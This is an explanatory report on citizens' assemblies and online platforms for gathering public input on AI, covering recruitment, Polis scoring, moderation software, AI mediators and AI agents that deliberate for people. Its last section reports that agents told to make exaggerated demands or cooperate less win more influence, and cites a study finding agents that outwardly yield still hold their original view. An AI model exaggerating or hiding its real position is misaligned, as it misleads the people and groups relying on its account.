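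The Belgian organisers tried to make it easy to take part. They paid each member 320 euros, arranged childcare for children under 12, and offered hotel rooms to members who lived more than 100 km from Brussels. People could sign up online, by post or by phone. All 60 members came at the start, and only three dropped out. These measures help people who want to come but can't afford to or have nobody to look after their children, but they do much less for people who aren't interested.

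The Belgian members were already interested in AI before the discussions began, rating their interest at 4.2 out of 5 on average. They gave 4.9 to the statement that AI has many useful applications, so few members seem to have doubted its usefulness. There are no matching scores for other Belgians, so it is hard to say how unusual this was. Members were less positive about trust, giving only 2.6 to "I trust artificial intelligence".

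Organisers could set a quota for attitudes to AI, as some already do for political views. They would need a good estimate of the whole population's attitudes, which usually requires a survey, but people who don't answer letters about AI may not answer surveys about it either.

### The Swiss assembly: who took part

The AI Center at EPFL, the federal technical university in Lausanne, organised the Swiss assembly with the University of Geneva. The Federal Statistical Office supplied the addresses of 7,000 people aged 16 or over throughout French-speaking Switzerland, balanced by age group and sex. A letter asked them to fill in a short online questionnaire about AI, where they could also volunteer for the assembly. The questionnaire was answered by 734 people.

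The organisers then held a weighted draw. They set targets for age, sex, education and political position, based on population statistics and on who had volunteered. They then adjusted each volunteer's chance of being drawn so that the selected group would match the targets as closely as possible. When someone drawn could not come, they drew a replacement the same way. The figures below, from the EPFL AI Center, compare the three groups.

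| | Survey respondents (734) | Volunteers (177) | Members (40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| University-level education | 44.0% | 49.2% | 37.5% |
| Live in the canton of Vaud | 17.3% | 26.6% | 22.5% |
| Political left (0–3 on a scale of 0 to 10) | 25.8% | 27.3% | 29.7% |
| Political centre (4–7) | 63.0% | 65.8% | 62.2% |
| Political right (8–10) | 11.2% | 6.8% | 8.1% |

The draw worked well for education, as graduates made up almost half the volunteers but little more than a third of the members. It was less effective at balancing political views. People on the right made up a smaller share of the volunteers than of the respondents, and of the 37 members who gave a position, only three placed themselves on the right, compared with eleven on the left. With numbers this small, one or two people dropping out can visibly change the assembly's makeup. The small canton of Jura ended up with eight members,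 while Geneva, which has far more people, had six.

The table compares members with survey respondents, not with the whole population. Only about a tenth of those contacted responded, and the organisers suspected that the technical subject put off people who felt they knew little about AI. The members were also unusual in ways that the targets did not cover. Most were in work, very few were unemployed, and most households had enough money or some to spare. Members also voted regularly in referendums. Unemployed people who never vote might have wanted something different from AI, but the assembly included few of them.

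The organisers drew the 40 members from the 734 people who answered their questionnaire, so they could check whether the members' views on AI differed from those of all respondents. But their report compares the two groups only on background and politics. Of all respondents, 37 per cent felt positive about AI's effect on society and 31 per cent felt negative, and readers cannot tell whether the members started out with a similar split. By the end, members reported a more favourable view of AI on average than before.

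### From eight clusters of issues to 20 proposals

The assembly met for four full days over two weekends. Demoscan, a Swiss association that specialises in such events, designed and ran the discussions. The members agreed on rules, such as sharing speaking time evenly and keeping discussions confidential.

The members spent most of the first day learning. Marcel Salathé, a professor at the EPFL AI Center, explained how AI developed, how it works and what resources it needs. Two national parliamentarians, one from the Centre party and one from the Greens, then discussed regulation and Switzerland's dependence on foreign technology. On the second day the members heard from Salathé again, and from Olga Baranova of the technology-policy association CH++. After questioning the speakers, they worked in small groups to list the issues they cared about, then voted on their preferences, which left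 eight clusters of issues.

On the third day the members cut the eight clusters to five, partly by merging those that overlapped. They then split into five groups, and each group wrote one or two objectives for one of the five. On the last day the groups drafted proposals, some for society in general and others for politicians. The whole assembly debated the drafts and voted where it had to choose between them. Members watched on a large screen as the wording changed, which made it harder for an organiser to alter a sentence's meaning while tidying it up. They approved 20 proposals, covering subjects from jobs to copyright.

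This procedure narrows the subject early. By the third day, members could address an issue outside the chosen five only as part of one of those five. The small groups also had a lot of influence, since a member who cared about jobs but joined the copyright group could comment on the jobs proposals only after others had drafted them. Some narrowing is unavoidable when 40 people have four days, but a proposal from "the assembly" may have started with about eight people and gained the others' approval in a single afternoon.

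### Assemblies and juries elsewhere

The Belgian panel and an Irish citizens' jury on AI in health care, both held in 2024, followed the same broad pattern but differed in how they recruited members and made decisions.

| | Switzerland, 2025 | Belgium, 2024 | Ireland, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First contact | 7,000 random letters | 16,200 random invitations | Open call to the public |
| Volunteers | 177 | 1,170 | 371 applicants |
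| Members | 40 | 60 | 24 |
| Meetings | Four days in person | Three weekends in person | Six online sessions, a weekend in person and a final online session |
| Decision | Votes to choose between drafts, then approval of the text | A vote on each of nine key messages | At least 80% support for each recommendation |

The Belgian case shows how much choice organisers have in setting quotas. They wanted 34 per cent of the members to be aged 16 to 24, far more than that group's share of the population, and got 38 per cent. Giving young people extra seats is defensible, since they will live with AI the longest, but it means that the panel was not meant to mirror the Belgian population. The panel also missed some of its targets. People with higher education took 28 of the 60 seats, against a target of about 25, and people with no schooling beyond primary level took two, against about four.

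The Irish jury skipped the first lottery. IPPOSI, a group that brings together patient organisations, scientists and industry, invited the public to apply, as RTÉ reported in *Public asked for their views on AI in healthcare*. More than 500 people expressed interest and 371 completed a detailed application, according to Saintraint (2025), in *IPPOSI Citizens' Jury on AI in Healthcare*. An independent process then drew 24 jurors at random to match census figures for gender, age, location, ethnicity and education. Because everyone in the draw had noticed the call and chosen to apply, the jury was closer in this respect to California's discussion groups than to the Swiss assembly.

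But its voting rules were stricter. Jurors rated each recommendation on a five-point scale: love it, like it, live with it, lament it or loathe it. A recommendation passed if at least 80 per cent chose one of the first three, so when all 24 voted, five opponents could block it. The jury passed 19 recommendations during its weekend together and another six in online votes in December. A high threshold protects minorities, but it also favours proposals that nobody minds much, because a juror who can "live with" a recommendation counts as much towards the 80 per cent as one who loves it.

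An earlier Australian jury on AI in health care did use random invitations. Thirty adults took part in March and April 2023, spending 15 days online and three in person, according to *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?*

In 2026 the Brussels region planned an autumn assembly of about 65 residents on responsible and sustainable digital technology, a broader subject than AI. Its experts include staff from FARI, a local AI institute (Hannaert, *FARI participe à la quatrième Assemblée citoyenne pour le climat de Bruxelles*, 2026).

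Supporters were still arguing for a global assembly on AI that September. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, the political theorist Hélène Landemore (2026) proposed that an assembly reflecting humanity's diversity should decide how fast the most advanced AI develops, independently of AI companies and national governments. The organisation Connected by Data had been studying options for a global assembly since at least 2024 (Davies, *Belgian Citizens' Panel on AI*, 2024). It is now the interim secretariat of Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to give local assemblies and global citizen deliberation a place in international AI governance. A global lottery would face Germany's problem of scattered registers on a much larger scale, because many countries have no complete list of residents to draw from.

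A stakeholder assembly is quite different from a citizens' assembly, despite the similar name. In spring 2026, 99 people spent a day in Edinburgh at what its designer called a stakeholder assembly. They came from government, the National Health Service, finance, universities, civic groups and the wider public, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI*. Such a group may know more than 99 randomly chosen Scots about how a hospital buys software. But stakeholders usually have an interest in the outcome, and an agreement between hospital managers, bankers and academics is not evidence of what the public would want. The Edinburgh participants seem to have recognised the difference, since one of their main recommendations was a permanent citizens' assembly on AI.

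### Can organisers steer the result?

Organisers could still get the answers they wanted from a perfectly selected assembly if they chose the question and the experts carefully enough. Petit and Oleart (2026), in *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, argue that something like this happened in Belgium. They attended all three weekends of the panel and concluded that it mainly built support for existing European policy, which they think large technology companies had shaped.

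Petit and Oleart's first complaint is that the panel's question takes AI's development for granted. Belgium's foreign ministry, FPS Foreign Affairs, chose AI as the theme and ran the panel with the help of consultants. It asked members for their views on "the further evolution and development" of AI in Europe, on the risks and opportunities, and on what European players should focus on over the next five years. A member who thought that Europe should build much less AI could say so, but would not be answering the question. The Australian jury considered a more open question: under which circumstances, "if any", health services should use AI to detect or diagnose disease.

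The choice of experts is more serious, because most members had to rely on them for facts. Petit and Oleart counted more than 40 experts, mostly from research, consulting and business. They found no trade unionists and no critics from groups that campaign on data rights or labour. They also report that the organisers thought members had been too critical of AI early on and changed the line-up for the last weekend to "re-balance" this. This is the most worrying part of their account. Organisers should correct factual mistakes, but a panel is partly meant to reveal members' criticism of AI.

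Facilitators also have influence. When a member remarked that a session on AI in defence had often mentioned Ukraine but not Israel's use of AI in Gaza, a moderator cut the member off and called on someone else. The expert briefly addressed the point later.

The organisers gave no opening lecture on AI because they thought any lecture would frame the discussion, and they let the members pick the themes. Petit and Oleart reply that this left members without a shared idea of what AI is, so the first day's demonstrations of 15 AI applications probably filled the gap, along with a reading list that ranged from a book by Microsoft's president to *Black Mirror*. Both sides have a point, because organisers who explain AI influence the members, but other material will influence them if the organisers don't.

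It is harder to show that the steering worked. Members' trust in AI rose from 2.6 to 3.8 out of 5 over the three weekends, and their agreement that AI threatens employment fell from 2.9 to 1.5. Friendly experts winning them over could explain these changes, but so could members becoming less afraid of AI as they learned about it. Members also didn't especially favor industry in their final text, where they wrote that AI monopolies could endanger democracy and suggested a tax on robots. Petit and Oleart could follow only the French-speaking working groups, though they found similar arguments in both languages. Nobody ran a second panel with different experts, which would be the best way to measure how much the experts mattered.

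The Swiss assembly raises a similar question on a smaller scale. Its main expert worked for the organiser, and its members proposed lasting public funding for AI research, naming as examples EPFL and Apertus, an open language model that EPFL helped to build. Salathé's talk covered Swiss AI initiatives, so some members may have first heard of Apertus there. But the members may well have favoured universities anyway. In the survey, which was held before the talks, 57 per cent of respondents trusted universities and research institutes to develop AI responsibly, compared with 10 per cent for technology companies.

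Organisers offer several safeguards in reply. At the Swiss assembly, people from outside EPFL ran the discussions, and in an exit survey members rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11. This rating suggests that the organisers behaved neutrally during the sessions. It is weaker evidence that they chose speakers fairly, because members can judge whether a talk seemed slanted but will not easily notice if a relevant speaker, such as a trade unionist, was never invited.

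An oversight committee is a better check because it can look at the list of speakers before the event. The Irish jury had an independent panel with experts in health care, digital policy, patient advocacy and ethics. One member was the health service's chief clinical information officer, according to The Irish Times' *Regulator sought for artificial intelligence in health sector*, so not every member was an outsider. Belgium's committee had conflicting roles because the organisers asked it both to oversee the panel and to promote it.

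Dissenting members also need a way to record their objections. The Irish process included a minority report, according to iheed's *Shaping the Future of AI in Healthcare* (2025). The Belgian report gives the reasons for the few abstentions and votes against. One member agreed with the message about keeping humans involved in AI decisions but abstained because he felt he had had very little chance to take part in the debate.

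## How do online platforms gather and combine views on AI?

Online platforms combine people's views in three main ways. Some have participants vote on each other's short statements, then pick out the statements with broad support. Others hold video discussions in small groups and survey people before and after. A third kind uses a language model to write a statement that a group can accept. In its 2026 statewide consultation on AI, California collected written answers, sorted them by theme with the help of AI and held live discussions. This approach did not closely follow any of the three.

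De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum (2026), in *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy*, think that most online deliberation still runs on everyday tools rather than special platforms. They mention a group that drafted ethical principles for AI using Zoom and Google Docs. In a meeting like that, a person writes up the result and the others can argue with them. On a special platform, software does much of this work, so the result depends partly on the rule the software follows.

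### Polis: finding statements that different groups accept

Polis (also written Pol.is) is a free platform that became well known when people in Taiwan used it to discuss new laws. Anthropic used it in 2023 to ask Americans for principles that an AI model should follow. The organiser poses a question and participants answer with short statements. Other participants can agree, disagree or pass, but they cannot write a response. This prevents long quarrels but also means nobody can ask a statement's author what they meant.

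The votes form a table with a row for each person and a column for each statement. Here is a tiny invented example:

| | Companies should pay for harm their AI does | Employers should not use AI to hire | The state should speed up data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Agree | Agree | Disagree |
| Ben | Agree | Agree | (no vote) |
| Chloe | Agree | Disagree | Agree |
| Dev | Pass | Disagree | Agree |

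The software first turns the votes into numbers: 1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. Few people vote on everything, so it fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. Ben hasn't voted on data centres, so he gets a third of a point in favour of them, although Ana, whose other votes match his, is against them. Someone who has voted only a few times may therefore be in the wrong place on the map at first.

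The next step reduces the table to two dimensions. A real conversation may have 200 statements, which would give each person 200 coordinates. Principal component analysis, a standard technique, finds the direction along which people's votes differ most, then a second direction, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. Each person's position along these two directions becomes a point on a flat map. In the example, the first direction mostly separates Ana and Ben from Chloe and Dev because of their views on hiring and data centres. The statement about paying for harm has little effect, since three of the four agreed and the other passed.

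The software then looks for clusters of points. It places a few centres on the map, assigns each person to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average position of its people, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. It tries different numbers of groups, usually from two to five, and keeps the number that separates people most clearly. The map leaves out a lot of detail, so two people who agree on the main dispute but disagree about AI in schools may land in almost the same place.

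Finally, the software scores each statement by how well it does across the groups. Christopher Small and colleagues, who described Polis's method in 2021, call this group-aware consensus. For each group, the software calculates

(agreements + 1) / (votes + 2)

and then multiplies the results for all the groups together. The extra 1 and 2 stop a handful of votes from counting for too much. If only one person in a group has voted on a statement, and agreed with it, the group's figure is two thirds instead of 100 per cent. In a group with hundreds of votes, the adjustment hardly matters.

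Suppose a conversation has a group of 60 people and a group of 20, and everyone votes on two statements.

| | Group of 60 | Group of 20 | Agreement overall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement A | 54 agree (90%) | 6 agree (30%) | 75% | 55/62 × 7/22 ≈ 0.28 |
| Statement B | 42 agree (70%) | 14 agree (70%) | 70% | 43/62 × 15/22 ≈ 0.47 |

Statement B ranks first even though fewer people agree with it. Because the groups' figures are multiplied, a low figure in any group pulls the score down, so a statement cannot do well with only the majority's support. Multiplying also gives each group the same weight whatever its size. One more agreement adds about 4.5 percentage points to the smaller group's figure but 1.6 to the larger group's.

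The ranking therefore depends on where the software draws the boundaries between groups. If it had put all 80 people in one group, statement A would have ranked first, with a score of 0.74 to statement B's 0.70. The boundaries depend on how people vote on all the other statements, and so on which statements participants happened to submit. A campaign that got 20 people to vote alike might even form its own group and gain something close to a veto.

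### What a consensus score leaves out

Polis's score favours statements that nobody strongly objects to, and it can rank a statement low even if it matters a great deal to a minority. Suppose all 20 people in the smaller group want AI kept out of primary schools, and none of the other 60 do. The statement scores about 0.015 and falls to the bottom of the list, although a quarter of the participants support it. Polis also shows which statements are typical of each group, so an organiser can still find this one, but a politician who reads only the list of consensus statements will miss it.

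Some rules from the theory of elections would protect the minority better. Suppose an organiser wants to pick four statements to represent 80 people, each standing for 20. Under a rule called justified representation, whenever at least 20 people all agree with the same statement, at least one of them must agree with one of the four chosen. This is a weak guarantee, because one satisfied person in 20 is enough. A stricter version, balanced justified representation, also matches each chosen statement with an equal number of people, so that one or two very popular statements cannot represent everybody.

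Hafid, Berriche and Cointet (2026), in *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation*, compared these rules with several others. They used data from Remesh, a platform where people write an opinion and vote on a few of the others' opinions. The participants were Americans answering questions about protest, not AI. The researchers focused on two divisive questions, with 105 and 307 participants, and counted someone as unrepresented if they agreed with none of the chosen opinions.

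Choosing the opinions with the most agreement left about as many people unrepresented as choosing at random, or more. This makes sense because the most popular opinions are often similar and appeal to the same people. A bridging rule, which favours opinions that normally opposed groups both accept, did better. Rules based on justified representation did better still when only a few opinions could be chosen. The best of these for choosing two or three opinions was Hafid and colleagues' own, which also tries to avoid near-duplicates.

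But no rule was best on every measure. Bridging was best at finding an opinion that every political group could accept, while a rule that aimed only for variety covered the widest range of views. The best rule depends on what the organiser wants to know. A legislator who wants a bill that both parties might pass has good reason to use bridging. Bridging is a poor choice for finding out what worries people about AI, because a worry can be serious without being widespread. Participants should at least know which rule the organiser has chosen, but Hafid and colleagues say they usually don't.

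The comparison is only indirect evidence about Polis, because it used a bridging rule that ranked each opinion by its lowest approval in any political group. Polis multiplies the groups' figures instead, so the two methods can rank opinions differently. For example, if all 60 people in the larger group and 10 of the 20 in the smaller group support a statement, Polis would score it 0.49, above the 0.35 it would give a statement with 60 per cent support in both groups. Ranking by lowest approval would reverse the order.

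Hafid and colleagues also had to know each participant's politics, while Polis groups people by their votes alone. Polis therefore doesn't have to ask a sensitive question, but it will not group members of a minority together if they vote in different ways. Disabled people, for example, might share a concern about hiring software but end up in different groups because they disagree on other issues.

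### The Stanford platform: video discussion without a moderator

Researchers at Stanford built the Stanford Online Deliberation Platform for deliberative polls, in which a random sample of people answers a survey, studies and discusses the issue, and answers the survey again. Participants talk by video, ideally in rooms of 8 to 15. The result is the change in their answers, and they aren't asked to agree on anything.

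Discussions on the platform have no human moderator in the room. In *Technology-Supported Moderation in Online Deliberation*, Gelauff, Goel and Sakshuwong (2026), who helped to develop the platform, describe how software does most of the moderator's job. After a short introduction, participants hear a recorded prompt about the first proposal, and arguments for and against it appear beside the video. Anyone who wants to speak clicks a button to join a queue that everybody can see. Each turn lasts up to 45 seconds, after which the speaker can rejoin at the back of the queue. Participants can interrupt for 15 seconds, mainly to report a technical problem or ask for clarification.

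The developers also tried a queue that gave priority to some speakers. It divided speaking time slightly more equally, but they chose the simple queue because people could see how it worked.

Some people are too shy to join the visible queue, so the software sends a private message to anyone who has been silent for about three minutes, inviting them to speak. A human moderator would usually have to invite them in front of everyone. AI uses a live transcript to identify arguments from the agenda that the group has barely discussed, and some messages include one of these.

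The group partly controls the pace. Any participant can start a private vote on moving to the next topic. The vote passes if more than half of those who respond agree, with at least two votes in favour, so two people could move everyone on if few respond. If a group stays on a topic for 20 per cent longer than planned, the software moves it on anyway.

Groups usually spend the last 15 minutes writing questions for experts. Each participant can propose one, and the others suggest improvements. They rank the questions using the Borda method, which gives a question more points the higher each person places it, and send the top two to a session that all the groups attend. Forty groups could produce 80 questions, more than a panel has time to answer, so a program clusters similar questions and picks a representative set. The organiser can let AI write a combined question for each cluster or keep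 the participants' own wording.

In a one-hour session, the recorded instructions take about five minutes and the questions for experts another 15. If ten people share the remaining 40 minutes equally, each can speak for four minutes. That is only a little more than the three minutes a member of the public often gets at a hearing, but each person speaks in five or more turns, so they can respond to what they have just heard.

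The software flags language that may be abusive, and participants can report each other for abuse or for going off topic. When someone is reported, the software polls the rest of the room, then passes the case to a human supervisor, who can mute or remove the person. The software does not correct false statements, a choice Gelauff and colleagues based on Stanford's rules for human moderators, who are also supposed to stay out of the argument.

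The organisers have most of their influence before the discussion starts, because they write the proposals and approve the arguments. If they leave out the argument that a company should not build a certain kind of AI at all, a participant can still raise it, but the platform will not display it or prompt quiet participants to consider it.

### Who stays until the end

The platform had hosted more than 30,000 people by the end of 2025, and AI had become one of its regular subjects. The table shows some of the larger deliberations on AI that Gelauff and colleagues list. The last column shows the total time people spent in the rooms divided by the number of participants.

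| Date | Place | Subject | Participants | Hours planned for each | Average hours attended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Four countries | Generative AI | 1,602 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| March 2024 | Taiwan | AI regulation | 468 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| October 2024 | Five countries | AI agents | 911 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| July 2025 | United States | AI for teenagers | 410 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| November 2025 | India and United States | AI agents | 535 | 2.5 | 1.7 |
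| November 2025 | India and United States | Frontier AI and AI wearables | 600 | 5.0 | 1.7 |

People missed much of the discussion, and in the longest of these events they attended only about a third of it on average. Rooms that finished early may account for some of the shortfall. But Gelauff and colleagues acknowledge that attendance can be volatile online, perhaps because accepting an invitation takes little commitment.

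Dropout affects the results because published reports generally count only the people who completed both surveys, and these people are probably more interested in the subject than those who left. A sample that was representative when people were invited may be less so by the second survey.

The two surveys alone also cannot show that discussion changed anyone's mind, since people may have read the news in between. So researchers compare the participants with a control group that answers the surveys but does not deliberate. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab used two control groups in California Considers, a deliberative poll on the state's future with a representative sample of more than 700 Californians. One control group received a video briefing and the other did not. If participants changed their views more than people who only watched the video, the briefing alone is unlikely to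 explain the participants' change.

### The Habermas Machine: letting AI write the group's statement

The Stanford platform avoids summarising what a group thinks, but Google DeepMind built an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, to do so. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described the system, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, in *Science* in 2024.

Each member of a small group first writes an opinion on a question. A language model uses all the opinions to draft several possible group statements. A second model predicts how each person would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines these predictions to choose a winner. The participants, who never talk to each other, read the winning statement and write criticisms of it. The models use the criticisms to produce new drafts and choose again, and the participants judge the result.

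The trials involved 5,734 people in Britain. When participants compared the AI's statements with those by human mediators, they preferred the AI's 56 per cent of the time and found them clearer and less biased. Participants' views also tended to move closer together. Tessler and colleagues repeated the main findings in an online citizens' assembly whose members resembled the British population.

A preference of 56 to 44 is modest, and the human mediators were fellow participants, not professionals. The stronger argument for the AI is that it could do in minutes what would otherwise need a skilled writer for every group. Models have also improved a lot since 2024, so their drafts should now be better.

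The main problem is whether a statement represents people who disagree, and better writing may not solve it. Tessler and colleagues found that successful statements took account of dissenting views as well as the majority's. Hafid and colleagues cite a less encouraging later study of a similar task, by Zhu and colleagues in 2025, in which language models' summaries of deliberations under-represented minority views. Those models were summarising rather than mediating, so participants had no chance to object to a draft. The Habermas Machine lets participants object, but they still depend on the model to include their objections in the next version.

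People may also accept a statement because it is vague. Most groups would probably accept "AI should be safe and benefit everyone", but it wouldn't help a government or company decide what to do. An organiser could check for this by asking participants what the statement would require in a particular case.

### Engaged California: a questionnaire, then live discussions

Engaged California is the main example of a government using an online platform to ask the public about AI. Before asking about AI, the state had used the programme twice. In 2025 it invited more than 3,000 people affected by the Los Angeles fires to discuss rebuilding, and they left over 2,500 comments and cast 3,977 votes on policy options, according to the California Office of Data and Innovation's *California wants to hear from you*. It then asked state employees how to make government more efficient. Carnegie Endowment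 (2025), whose California office helps to develop the programme, praised the first pilot for responding quickly to those affected by the fires, but said the programme would need deeper deliberation and ways to hold officials accountable as it grew.

In the consultation on AI, participants created a profile, answered questions about themselves, described how AI was affecting their work and suggested what the government should do. They could also ask to be considered for the live discussions. The state's instructions for this phase included no step for reading or voting on other people's answers, so it was closer to a written comment process than to Polis.

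The live discussions took place. After the questionnaire closed, the programme announced on its website that small groups were meeting, and Engaged California's *What we heard* lists live discussions among the sources of the results. Over 2,700 people took part in the consultation as a whole, more than five times as many as answered any of the three national calls for comment on AI described earlier, but only about one in 14,000 Californians.

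The results page gives one total for both phases. It does not show how many people joined the live discussions, or the participants' ages, incomes or occupations. It states only that the programme "worked to get answers from diverse groups all over the state". These details matter because the state planned to choose the smaller groups by lottery from people who had answered the questionnaire and said they were interested, according to the Office of Data and Innovation. Even if the groups matched the state's workforce, as the California Governor's Office wanted, their members would still have been self-selected.

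The target group was also limited to the workforce, which suits a consultation about jobs. But the results page presents the answers as views on how AI should be "built, used, and governed", and retired people and parents at home have a stake in that too.

While people were still responding, a dashboard showed officials which regions and industries were missing, according to Government Technology's *In the Age of AI, a New Approach to Public Engagement*. This helps only if staff then seek out the missing people. AB 2103, a bill to write the programme into law, would have gone further by requiring reports on participants' demographics and how the state had identified them, according to an analysis by the California Legislature.

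The state planned online discussions with facilitators, on topics drawn from the questionnaire. Participants had to promise, among other things, to share speaking time and to challenge "the idea, not the person". The programme also gave them a glossary, published in Engaged California's *Participation*, so that they would all use terms such as "automation" and "training data" in the same way. The Belgian panel did not start from shared definitions, which its critics thought was a mistake.

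Definitions can also influence a discussion. According to the glossary, some monitoring of workers can improve operations, while other monitoring can raise privacy concerns. This definition is balanced, but a warehouse worker who finds all such monitoring degrading might not consider it neutral.

### How California used AI to sort the answers

In California's consultation, staff could ask a language model questions about the comments as they came in, such as which themes were emerging. AI later helped sort the comments into categories for the report.

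The best account of how this works comes from the earlier consultation with state employees, described in the California Office of Data and Innovation's *How we used AI to lift the voices of California state employees* (2026). Over ten weeks, 1,469 employees left 2,477 comments. The team wanted to rank solutions by popularity, so it had a model extract the problems and solutions from each comment. This failed because the comments were long, contained several ideas and described similar things in different ways. The team sorted the comments by theme instead.

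Researchers began by sorting a random sample of comments by hand to develop a list of categories, which ultimately had 10 themes and 65 subthemes. A model then labelled the remaining comments, and data engineers compared its labels with the researchers' and looked for themes it used too often. Most comments got four subthemes or fewer, but the model sometimes applied all 65 when it couldn't identify a comment's topic. The team rewrote the model's instructions with clearer definitions and labelled the last difficult cases by hand.

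An error like that is easy to spot. It would be harder to notice if a model regularly put complaints about being watched at work under "productivity", because each label would look reasonable on its own. Comparing the model's labels with human ones can reveal this if the sample contains enough of those complaints. If they make up only 1 per cent of comments, a sample of 200 will contain about two.

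Labels also show what people talked about but not what they wanted. "The state should pay for AI training" and "training won't help me when my job is gone" could both go under "training", though they call for opposite policies. Polis would keep these as two separate statements and let people vote on each. A questionnaire lets people explain their views at greater length, but someone has to read the comments under each theme to find out whether people agreed.

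California has released the raw data for independent analysis, according to Government Technology. This makes it easier for outside researchers to sort the comments again with other categories or another model and see whether the same themes rank highest.

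## Can AI agents deliberate on people's behalf?

AI agents can already argue for a person's views in a discussion, and people who try this tend to rate it as fair. But nobody has shown that the agents reach the conclusions those people would have reached themselves. Early tests also suggest that agents would give some people more influence than others.

An agent here is a program, built on a language model, that interviews a person about a topic and then argues for that person's views in a written discussion with other people's agents. The Habermas Machine also uses AI, but its participants write their own opinions and criticisms. With an agent, a nurse could have a say in ten discussions about AI in one week without attending any of them.

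In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) judge an agent that stands in for a person by whether the group reaches the same outcome as if that person had taken part. They found it feasible to train models to represent people this way in a consensus-finding task. The standard is hard to meet because people change their minds during discussions, so an agent has to predict which arguments would persuade the person it represents.

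### Agents that agree too easily

Anthis, Burke and colleagues at Google DeepMind and the University of Chicago published *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* in November 2026. The study used a short interview with an opening question and two follow-ups. Five agents then discussed the topic, each sending one message per round. After each round, another AI, the Policy Writer, drafted or revised a policy.

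In the first experiments, a language model answered as each of 368 invented characters, whose life stories were based on the make-up of the American population. Because no real people took part, the experiments can show how the process behaves, but not what Americans want.

In 1,000 of these deliberations, the agents wrote rules for AI swarms, which are groups of agents that work together with little human direction. The Policy Writer could let a discussion run for up to 20 rounds, but it ended every one after five, the minimum, because the agents already agreed. In 90 per cent of cases, the simulated person found the rule they most wanted in their group's policy. But in 69 per cent of cases, they also found it in the policy of a group they weren't in. The policies were often alike, and 916 of them required human approval for some kinds of action.

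The subject may have been uncontroversial, but language models also tend to agree with each other. *The Social Laboratory* (2025) reports that in 362 debates between agents built on a small model, the final positions were usually very similar, although nobody had told the agents to seek consensus. Some of this agreement may be superficial. *Silent Dissent* (2026) examined models' internal activity and found that agents that gave in to a majority still represented the premise they had started with.

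Vague wording may also have made agreement easy, as it can with the Habermas Machine's statements. Anthis and colleagues therefore switched to budgets, in which more money for one priority means less for another. On AI and the economy, for example, the agents had to divide 100 per cent among economic growth, laws protecting human work, higher taxes on AI companies and a universal basic income.

### Which instructions give an agent more influence?

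The researchers measured influence by how close the group's final budget was to the one the simulated person had wanted before the discussion. Here is an invented example:

| | Growth | Work protection | Taxes | Basic income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person's budget | 10% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| The group's budget | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Difference | 15 | 15 | 10 | 10 |

The differences add up to 50. Every point that moves from one priority to another counts twice, so the total is halved to 25. Subtracting this from 100 gives a similarity of 75 points. Identical budgets would score 100, and budgets with no spending in common would score zero.

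Anthis and colleagues randomly varied agents' instructions across 5,947 budget deliberations. Agents had more influence when instructed to write longer messages, cooperate less or demand specific percentages. Exaggerated demands also increased their influence, but less than accurate ones. Whether agents relied on logic or emotional appeals made no significant difference. Agents that spoke later in each round had more influence. Agents built on Claude Opus 5 had the most influence and those built on Mistral Large the least.

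The researchers then ran another 6,000 deliberations using only Google's Gemini models. The table shows the effect sizes from that experiment. The first two figures are average effects scaled to the full range of the instruction.

| Change | Gain in similarity (points) |
|---|---|
| Messages of 100 words instead of 5 | About 3.4 |
| Lowest cooperativeness score instead of highest | About 3.1 |
| Stating the person's exact percentages | 2.5 |
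| Making exaggerated numerical demands | 2.1 |
| Speaking last in each round instead of first | 1.8 |
| Most influential Gemini model instead of least | 1.3 |

Having an agent in the discussion made the final budget more similar to the simulated person's own by 6.2 points on a 100-point scale. Similarity averaged 75.0, compared with 68.8 for groups in which that person had no agent. Going from very short messages to long ones therefore made more than half as much difference as having an agent.

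Organisers could fix some of this by limiting message length, rotating the speaking order and giving everyone the same model. Cooperativeness is harder to regulate, because an agent that refuses to compromise may be representing a stubborn person accurately.

### What 746 people thought of it

The researchers next preregistered their hypotheses and ran an experiment with 746 Americans, recruited from an online survey platform with quotas for age, gender, ethnicity and politics. Each person tried three processes in random order, each on a different AI topic, and later rated them side by side.

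| Process | What happened | Average satisfaction out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | The person discussed the budget with four AI agents playing other people | 7.6 |
| Pluralistic agents | An agent interviewed the person, then spoke for them in a discussion with other agents | 6.9 |
| Single AI | The Policy Writer interviewed the person, read four simulated interviews and wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

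In a study by Anthis and colleagues, participants preferred having an agent to giving their views to a single AI, but they liked speaking for themselves most. They answered a questionnaire after each process. Satisfaction was 0.38 standard deviations higher for direct discussion than for the single AI, and 0.26 higher for agents, so agents recovered 68 per cent of the gap.

The same calculation gives about 58 per cent for the side-by-side ratings and 40 per cent for ratings given during the processes, so 68 per cent is the highest of the three satisfaction results. For fairness, measured with questions about matters such as bias and influence, the figure was 82 per cent, and agents and direct discussion did not differ significantly. Agents recovered much of the gaps, though the gaps were fairly small.

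The bigger limitation is that each direct discussion involved one human and four AI agents, so the study does not compare agents with a human group, let alone a citizens' assembly. Opinion split evenly when the researchers asked people to compare having an agent with a discussion among humans, but nobody had taken part in such a discussion during the study. Some participants struggled to keep up with the AI agents, which may have lowered the score for speaking directly. A human group might have been slower, and it might have been friendlier or ruder.

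Better agents may not make people happy to let an agent deliberate for them. Participants generally thought their agents had represented them accurately, and their ratings of accuracy explained almost none of the preference for direct discussion. One complained of having "no agency in the discussion despite the short interview". Another felt that their agent had been "steamrolled". People with less cooperative agents were keener on delegating, and these agents also had more influence in the simulations. If everyone chose the agent they found most satisfying, compromise might become much harder.

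### Habermolt: agents on a public website

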